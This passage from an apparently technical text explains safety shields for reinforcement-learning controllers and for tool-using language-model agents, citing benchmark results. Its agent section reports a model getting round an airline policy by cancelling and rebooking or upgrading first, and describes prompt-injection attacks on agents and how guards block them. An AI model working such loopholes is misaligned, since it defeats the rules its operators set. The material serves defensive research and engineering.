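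A program checks the model against recorded data by testing, for each state and action, whether the model allows the state that followed. A single exception invalidates the proof. This check finds errors much sooner than counting collisions does. A hundred ten-minute trips with two decisions per second give 120,000 steps to compare, but only a hundred chances to observe a trip ending in a crash. However, the steps are not independent, and steps recorded on dry roads don't test the model on ice.

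An engineer can measure excessive caution by comparing the guard with the most permissive safe guard, computed for a small version of the problem. If even that computation takes too long, the engineer can simulate each refused action followed by the best available escape. If the system usually survives, the guard may be too conservative. This test overstates excessive caution because an unsafe action can still turn out well when the worst case does not occur.

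The rate of intervention is harder to interpret. A rate near zero may mean the policy has learned to act safely, or that the tests never came close to danger and so say little about the guard. A very high rate means the shield is controlling the system in place of the agent. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents to choose both a control input and the time until the next one. In a pendulum test where the agent could choose only the input, the shield intervened in 80.6% of steps, and the system effectively became a standard linear controller.

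### What a run without collisions proves

If each trial independently ends in a collision with probability p, the chance of n trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. So after n trials without a collision, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

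| Trials | 95% limit after no collisions | 95% limit after one collision | Chance of no collisions if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.005% |

Some failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. To show that cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a purely statistical guarantee for a learned policy would take an unrealistic amount of data.

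The calculation also assumes that the guard, the policy and the conditions stay the same. If an engineer repairs the guard after a crash, the count restarts from zero. Further training can lead the policy into states that the earlier trials missed. A harsher test is to train an agent that is rewarded for causing collisions and let it choose among the actions the guard permits. If it never causes a collision, that is better evidence than the same number of ordinary trips, though not a proof.

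Comparisons between guarded and unguarded learners can mislead in other ways. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published results with the original code. ("Run time assurance" is an engineering term for a shield that monitors a controller and overrides it.) They found three kinds of unfairness:

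- The unguarded agents had to cope with a wider range of starting positions.
- The unguarded agents had to learn how to carry on after a crash that should have ended the run.
- The researchers had tuned the settings only for their own method.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many studies also report a single training run, even though the result can depend heavily on the random numbers used. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work and call for at least five runs.

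### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

The braking-distance guard permits a car at 20 m/s to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second if it is at least 54.35 metres from a wall. This assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². Suppose the brakes have worn and manage only 4 m/s², and the car accelerates exactly at the boundary:

1. In half a second, the car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It has 44.1 metres left.
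2. At 5 m/s², it would need 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop, so it would come to rest just at the wall.
3. At 4 m/s², it needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres. It hits the wall at √(21² − 2 × 4 × 44.1) = 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h.

A car that starts braking from speed v at the last permitted moment hits the wall at v√(1 − b′/b), where b is the assumed braking rate and b′ is the true, lower rate. Because of the square root, a small overestimate of the braking rate greatly increases the impact speed. If the brakes are 2% weaker than assumed, the car hits the wall at 3 m/s.

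The first sign of trouble appears under full braking, when the margin d − v²/(2b) should stay constant but instead shrinks by 2 metres in the first half second. By then the crash is unavoidable, and the fallback controller cannot help because it uses the same brakes. The error is much easier to find in ordinary driving. A full-brake stop on an empty road endangers nobody, and if the car decelerates at less than 5 m/s², the model is wrong.

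The remedy is to compute the guard for the weakest plausible brakes. With b = 4, the car needs 65.4 metres before it may accelerate, about 11 metres more than before. If the brakes prove good, a guard that updates its bounds from measurements can recover some of the extra distance, as in the train example of Feng and colleagues.

### Wrong or incomplete sensing

Even with a correct model, a guard needs to receive the correct state. Hunt and colleagues trained agents on images of simulated environments. An object detector estimated the positions of the objects that mattered for safety, and the guard used only these positions, while the agent learned from the whole image. The detector needed just one picture of each object and one background, which a program combined into artificial training images. The safety proof makes four assumptions:

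1. The detector finds every safety-relevant object and places it within a distance ε of its true position.
2. The system starts in a safe state, and permitted actions always lead to states that have another safe action.
3. The model of the motion includes everything that can really happen.
4. The description of what the agent can do is also correct.

For a vehicle and a fixed obstacle, the resulting guard is the braking-distance formula with a perception margin subtracted from the measured distance. If the estimated positions of the car and the wall can each be off by half a metre, the distance between them can be off by 1 metre. At 20 m/s, the car may then accelerate only if the measured distance is at least 55.35 metres, instead of 54.35. In all four test environments, the guarded agents explored without entering an unsafe state, even where unsafe behaviour would have earned the highest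 reward.

The first assumption Hunt and colleagues make is demanding for a real camera, although they call their assumptions mild. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian, the guard has no position to work with, and no margin can make up for that. The researchers acknowledge that their method covers only one common type of detection error. Their formula also has no margin for errors in speed. A car can measure its own speed at the wheels, but it may have to calculate another car's speed from successive images. If each position can be off by half a metre and the images are a tenth of a second apart, the calculated speed can be off by 10 m/s.

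Typical signs of such errors are objects that jump or vanish between images, and permitted sets that change abruptly while the car drives steadily. An engineer can check the detector against positions from another instrument, such as a laser scanner. The engineer should count missed objects separately from misplaced ones, because a larger ε compensates for misplaced objects, while missed objects require a better detector or a second sensor.

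*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studies observations that are correct but incomplete. Like the earlier guards for late observations, its shield accounts for every state that fits the observations so far. The shield's model must contain every possible transition and the correct observations for each state. Otherwise the set of states can exclude the true one, and the shield protects the agent against the wrong dangers. If the set becomes empty, the model or the sensor must be wrong.

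A large set of possible states usually makes the guard more restrictive, and the remedy is to let the agent gather information. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without meeting a moving robot that it could see only from nearby. When the shield blocked two directions, the agent scanned its surroundings, which narrowed down where the robot could be. But agents that received the set of possible states without a shield still took unsafe actions, sometimes even after training.

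### States with no permitted action

If a guard is sound and its model covers everything that happens, a system that starts in the winning region never reaches a state where the guard permits no action. When a real system does reach such a state, engineers can narrow down the fault by comparing the record of its last step with the model. If the model allowed that step, the guard is at fault, perhaps because of a rounding error or because two separately computed guards have no action in common. If the model ruled the step out, the fault is in the model or the sensors.

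Guards that accept some risk can also run out of permitted actions through bad luck. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort states into four categories:

| State | Meaning | Actions the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the risk limit | All |
| Critical | Some actions are within the limit | Those within the limit |
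| Dangerous | No action is within the limit, but nothing bad has happened yet | Only the least risky |
| Unsafe | The system has violated the specification | None |

Counting visits to dangerous states gives an earlier warning than counting collisions, since a system may pass through many such states before it crashes. Whatever the cause, the system then needs a fallback that its designer has chosen in advance. If no safe action exists even at the start, Könighofer and colleagues see lowering the safety requirements, where possible, as the practical solution.

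Carr and colleagues point out that a guard that only has to avoid bad states may end up blocking every action. They therefore also require it to keep a goal within reach, which rules out dead ends. This requires a more exact model. If the model includes some transitions that never occur, a guard that only avoids bad states remains safe, but one that must also keep a goal within reach may not, because the only route to the goal in the model might depend on one of those transitions.

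### Too much caution

Records of past operation provide a simple test of whether a guard is too cautious. If people have done something safely thousands of times, a good guard should seldom have stopped them. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a NASA system for small aircraft. The system predicts the paths of several escape manoeuvres and compares them with a terrain map that includes a safety buffer. It takes control when the last workable manoeuvre is about to become impossible, so it is a guard with a fallback controller.

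In simulations of more than 60,000 conditions, the system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of cases. Hook and colleagues then fed it position data from more than 8,000 real flights. In over 30% of these flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once. Most of these interventions came during training manoeuvres and practice circuits around an airport, when a sudden change of course could itself be dangerous.

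If one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without such a system, the system would save about one flight in every 100,000 and disturb at least 30,000. Even a sound guard gives no protection once its users switch it off, and Hook and colleagues cite earlier findings that pilots "tuned out" ground warnings or disabled the system because of frequent false alarms.

The system already suppresses interventions near runways, which reduces the problem considerably, and Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning. Each such exception also removes some protection, so engineers need to repeat the crash simulations after every change. The 30% figure is approximate because the calculations left out wind and the recorded altitudes caused at least one of the false activations.

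### Answers that come too late

A guard's answer must arrive within the control period. Suppose the computation occasionally takes 0.3 seconds too long, and the car in the braking example keeps accelerating in the meantime. After 0.8 seconds, the car is 37.7 metres from the wall, moving at 21.6 m/s. Even with the full 5 m/s² of braking, it hits the wall at 9.5 m/s. This delay is about as harmful as brakes a fifth weaker than assumed.

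Occasional slow checks show up in the longest times in the timing log, but an average can hide them. If one check in a thousand takes a full second, the average can still be 0.1 seconds. The tests should run on the final hardware and include the time spent processing sensor data. In the experiments of Hunt and colleagues, for example, the object detector added computing time in every environment.

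One remedy is to include the longest possible delay in the control period T. With T = 0.8 seconds, the guard requires 63.3 metres before the car may accelerate. Another is to compute more of the guard in advance, which makes the checks faster. As a last resort, a timer can start the fallback controller whenever the guard returns no result in time. The timer has to run independently of the guard so that it still works if the guard stalls.

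### Switching the guard off after training

Engineers may want to remove a guard after training because it is too cautious, or because the policy is easier to analyse on its own. Hamilton and colleagues tested how well policies work without the guard. They trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions, and docking in three dimensions. During docking, the guard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to little more than 0.2 m/s near the target.

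They trained each configuration ten times and tested each final policy 100 times with the shield and without it. The success rates below are for PPO, an on-policy algorithm, with a shield that switched to a fallback controller at the last moment:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
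| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the shield. In the docking task, for example, an agent could rely on the shield to slow it down and never learn to slow down itself. Dependence varied between training runs with identical settings and was more common with PPO than with the off-policy algorithm they tested. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. However, the penalty was only 0.001 points per step in runs of at most 1,000 steps, compared with 1 point for a successful docking, and they did not test larger penalties.

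The policies that performed best without a shield had mostly trained without one, under a penalty for violating the safety limits. Training this way is acceptable only where violations do no harm, as in a simulator. If training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a shield with a penalty for interventions. The best results came from shields with a predefined safe set that intervened only at the last moment, which they attribute to the policy having more freedom to explore. *Learning When to Act* also includes a test without the shield, in which a reward for stability could not replace it.

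Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield during training, after the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. They either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over six tasks:

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
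| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

As the shield fades out, the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and learns from the result, while the shield still blocks most other forbidden actions. The low count during learning partly reflects this protection, so the fall from 502 violations to 5 after learning is the more informative comparison. Five violations may be tolerable if the guard was only preventing minor damage, but not if each one is a serious crash. In that case, the guard should stay on, and engineers should test the policy without it only in a simulator, to see how much the policy depends on the guard.

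### Making a guard readable

An automatic check cannot detect an error in the specification itself. A person might, but not by reading a table with hundreds of thousands of entries, so Rieder and colleagues turn the guard into small decision trees that an engineer or operator can read in three stages.

Suppose an operator asks why a car at position 3 may not keep its speed when there is an obstacle at position 7. The first tree sorts states by risk and classes this one as critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows which actions the guard permits in critical states, and below 5 metres it permits only braking. The third lists the consequences of the refused action. Keeping speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

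They compared the sizes of these trees with the original tables and with a single tree for the whole guard:

| Task | Entries in the table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the risk tree | Average nodes in an action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft on a taxiway | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

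The risk tree puts every state of the model in its correct category, so its smaller size involves no approximation. The size does depend on choosing good questions for the tree, and engineers can supply useful quantities for these, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and have not yet tested whether people understand them. The explanations also come from the same model as the guard. If that model assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² when it can only brake at 4 m/s², the tree will give a clear but wrong reason why accelerating is safe. But an engineer can see the threshold in the tree and question it.

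### The record of a guard on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. Hard turns can make a pilot lose consciousness or orientation, and a working aircraft may then fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up just before a crash becomes unavoidable. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

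Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (*Auto GCAS*). The head of the company's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many when she announced in December 2026 that Israel would install it on its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it on two of its aircraft types.

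In some of these cases it is fairly clear what would have happened without a guard, though this is often hard to know. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over the same training range in Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft, and the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving their lives.

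In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the designers gave preventing nuisance warnings, a kind of unwanted intervention, a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, likewise requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

The published save counts do not include flight hours or unneeded activations, so they cannot show how often the system fails or disturbs a pilot. They also come from aircraft with human pilots, who have strong reasons to stay well away from the ground. A learning agent that earns more reward close to the boundary would rely on its guard far more often.

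## Guards for software agents that act through tools

A language model can act by calling *tools*. A tool is a function that another program carries out, such as sending an email, changing a customer's record or running a piece of code. At each step, the language model either writes a reply or names a tool and its arguments, and then reads the result. The safety objective usually comes from a *written policy*, a document of rules such as an airline's terms for refunds. (It has nothing to do with the learned policies of reinforcement learning.)

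For a software agent that acts through tools, the guard g(s, a) is a condition on a tool call. The action a is the call with its arguments, and the state s consists of the company's records and the conversation so far. When the guard forbids a call, the shield usually returns an error message, and the language model tries something else.

### An airline refund

Suppose an airline wants never to pay back a non-refundable fare. Economy fares become non-refundable 24 hours after purchase, unless insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Business fares stay refundable, but no fare is refundable once a flight on the booking has departed. The written policy therefore lets the agent cancel and refund a booking only if it is eligible. The guard needs four state variables:

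| Variable | Where the guard finds it |
|---|---|
| flown: a flight has departed | Flight records |
| age: time since purchase | Booking record and clock |
| cabin | Booking record |
| covered: insurance covers the reason | Insurance record and the customer's own account |

It permits the call "cancel and refund" if

¬flown ∧ (age ≤ 24 hours ∨ cabin = business ∨ covered).

The airline also lets any passenger move to a higher cabin by paying the difference. A customer who bought an economy ticket for $200 three days ago, without insurance, now wants the money back:

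| Call | Guard's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel and refund | Forbidden, not eligible | Nothing changes |
| Upgrade to business for $300 | Permitted, the customer pays the difference | Business ticket, $500 paid |
| Cancel and refund | Permitted, business class | Refund of $500 |

The guard permitted both calls that went through, yet the airline has paid back a $200 fare that was non-refundable.

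One remedy is to give the guard memory, as with the robot that must not stay on a bomb. The guard can then record that $200 of the price is non-refundable and permit a refund of only $300. But memory is not enough if every business ticket carries a right to a full refund, because after the upgrade the agent must either pay back the $200 or withhold money that the airline owes. In that case the guard has to look ahead and forbid the upgrade, just as it has to make a car brake before the wall is close.

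Language models find such sequences without being prompted to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline conversations, the written policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, but the model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. The correct response under the test's scoring was a refusal. The model stopped using these workarounds when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a change. A language model can interpret that statement, but a guard that checks single calls cannot use it until someone translates "any path" into state variables and look-ahead.

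### Which written rules a program can check

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents that use tools. Of these, 61% stated no rules for the agent, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They then studied the rules for an airline agent and an in-car assistant, along with rules they had a language model draft for a medical-records assistant. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements. Most needed only a check on the tool call's arguments, for example that the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

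The other requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or matters of judgement. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably determine what counts as asking. An engineer could block the compensation tool until the user types the exact word "compensation", which is easy to check but is a different rule.

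Hong and colleagues wrote most of the enforceable checks by hand and tested agents with and without them:

| Test | Language model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no guard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

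There were no violations with the guard, but this follows from the design, since the same checks both blocked and counted them. The gains on the airline tasks could be chance. The other gains probably arose because the language model could see from the error message which rule it broke and look for another way to finish the task. Newer language models probably break fewer rules than the two tested.

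Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or tracking of where information flows. But this is a count of individual requirements, and combining rules can create a loophole even when each rule needs only a simple check, as in the refund example.

### Rules written by language models

Writing checks by hand takes time, so several systems have a language model translate the document. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small language for writing checks as rules. Each rule has a trigger (such as a payment), a condition (such as an amount above a limit) and a response (such as asking the user to confirm). *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites AgentSpec's results for embodied agents, where rules written by a language model had 96% precision and 71% recall, so they rarely raised a false alarm but missed about three in ten of the cases they should have caught. *ShieldAgent* (2025)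 also extracts rules from policy documents, but a language model still plans how to check them while the agent runs, so the guard can misjudge a situation even when the rule is right.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof:

1. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to permit an action, and a contract that states what must hold before and after the function runs.
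2. The system asks the user about ambiguities. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
3. It generates tests and repairs the function until the function passes.
4. A program verifier proves that the function satisfies the contract, or reports an error that leads to another repair.
5. While the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments.

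On a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools, the method reduced the average success rate of attacks on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% to zero. The agents completed 63% of their tasks, up from 42% without a defence. Asking a language model directly whether each action was allowed also stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 40% of their tasks. The attack success rate had already reached zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the proof step, so this benchmark cannot measure what that step contributes. On a second benchmark, with rules about what certain users may do on websites, the method with GPT-4o let through 1% of forbidden actions, and 9% of its refusals were wrong.

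The results depended heavily on how the shield responded to a forbidden action. Ending the whole task stopped all attacks, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the tool call, without an explanation, let the agent complete 45% of tasks. Blocking the call and telling the agent which rule it had broken raised this to 63%.

Yu and colleagues use a language model only to translate instructions into rules. The model must build each rule from a fixed list of conditions that people wrote, such as "the cabin is basic economy". A program then checks whether the rule can work. In one case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The program found defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. After repairs and the removal of duplicates,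 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. The guard takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

They tested the guard on τ²-bench with a small open language model and counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules:

| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Shop, no guard | Shop, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
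| Share of these that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39% | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32% | 48% | 41% | 48% |

The remaining violations are false permissions, and most come from missing rules. In the shop, 21 of the 40 fell under two clauses that had no compiled rule.

The program's checks cannot detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In a test with a telephone company, the written policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The language model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. NASA's ground-collision system was tested in the same way on recorded flights.

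A guard can also be too conservative for one job and suitable for another. To protect agents from instructions that attackers hide in messages and files, Yu and colleagues compiled rules that, in most cases, let an agent send or change something only if the user has named the recipient or target. In a simulated Slack workspace, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on names it had found by reading. On travel bookings, task completion fell only from 75% to 70%.

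### What the proofs cover

A translated rule can pass many automatic checks and still be wrong. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate documents into Cedar, a language for access rules. An analyser checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a language model checks whether their meaning is right. When the researchers replayed recorded runs of a medical-records assistant, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the assistant tried to change a record.

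Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the written policy than hand-written ones. But they did not measure whether legitimate tasks could still succeed, and a guard that forbade every change would have scored at least as well. Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so it would miss the upgrade followed by a refund unless another component recorded the upgrade and passed that information to it.

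For agents that run code, *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, where they apply to whatever a program does. A language model translated 607 written policies into rules for less than three cents each, and every translation compiled within two attempts. Compiling shows only that a rule is well formed, so two language-model agents reviewed all the policies to check their meaning, and people reviewed a random 100.

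These systems therefore offer different kinds of evidence:

| System | Who writes the rules | What a program establishes | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Engineers | The checks behave as intended on test data | The checks match the document |
| Miculicich and colleagues | Language model | Proof that the function satisfies its contract | The contract matches the document, and the arguments are right |
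| Yu and colleagues | Language model, from a fixed list | Each rule can function | Each rule matches its clause |
| Mondl and colleagues | Language model | Valid syntax, no contradictions found | The rules match the document |
| *ActPlane* | Language model | The rules compile | The rules match the document |

Only one of the five has a proof, and a language model wrote the contract that the proof refers to. Miculicich and colleagues say that a user has to check this contract by hand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if the document and the formal rules agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. Proving this agreement would require a formal version of the document's meaning, which is what the translation is supposed to produce.

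### What a car has that a booking agent lacks

A few equations predict where a braking car will stop. For a closed booking system, the tools' code could similarly be used to predict the consequences of an action, and an engineer could run the backward algorithm on a simplified version of that code. None of the five systems does this. Outside a closed system, there is no list of what a recipient may do with an email or what a downloaded script may change.

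*ProbGuard* (2025) comes closer to looking ahead by estimating the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Its tests involved driving and embodied agents, whose states are easier to list than those of agents doing office work.

GRADUS, a system by Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes actions in a form that a guard with look-ahead could use. A language model reads the written policy, the tools' code and the data formats, and describes each action as a *guarded operator*, a list of conditions with the outcome that follows from each. For example, the operator for cancelling separates bookings that lead to a refund from those that require a refusal. The operators also show how one action, such as changing a booking, alters the conditions for the next. But Ping and colleagues use them to generate training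 tasks and lessons, not to block calls. This training raised a language model's average score on τ²-bench from 59% to 89%. It makes violations less likely but does not rule any out.

**A complete state.** Distance and speed are enough for the car and the wall. A refund may depend on whether the customer is ill or what a colleague promised by phone, and the records may contain neither fact. Even a fact in the conversation can be hard to extract. The banking guard of Yu and colleagues counted a payment as requested if the recipient was already in the account's history. In 8 of 288 simulated attacks, the guard therefore let the agent pay a known recipient when only the attacker had asked for the payment.

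One advantage of software is that refusing a call usually leaves the records unchanged. But if an agent cancels a flight and the guard then blocks the new booking, the customer is left without a seat. Some rules also require an action. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), for example, an in-car assistant must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. A guard can stop the assistant from turning on the air conditioning until those windows are closed, but something else has to close them.

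Engineers can usually agree on whether a car has hit a wall, but written policies leave more room for dispute, even in benchmarks. Princeton's page on the original airline test, *Benchmark*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including contradictions in the written policy. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the airline agent needed the customer's confirmation before changing a record. The unguarded agent's violation rate was 66.3%, but it drops to 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several announced changes.

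The same guard refused to upgrade the cabin on basic economy tickets, because its rule against changing those bookings covered every use of the tool. Yu and colleagues count these as false refusals, since another clause permits such upgrades. But the refusals would have closed one of the two loopholes that Claude Opus 4.5 found. Whether the guard is too strict here depends on what the airline wanted to prevent, which is unclear from the written policy.
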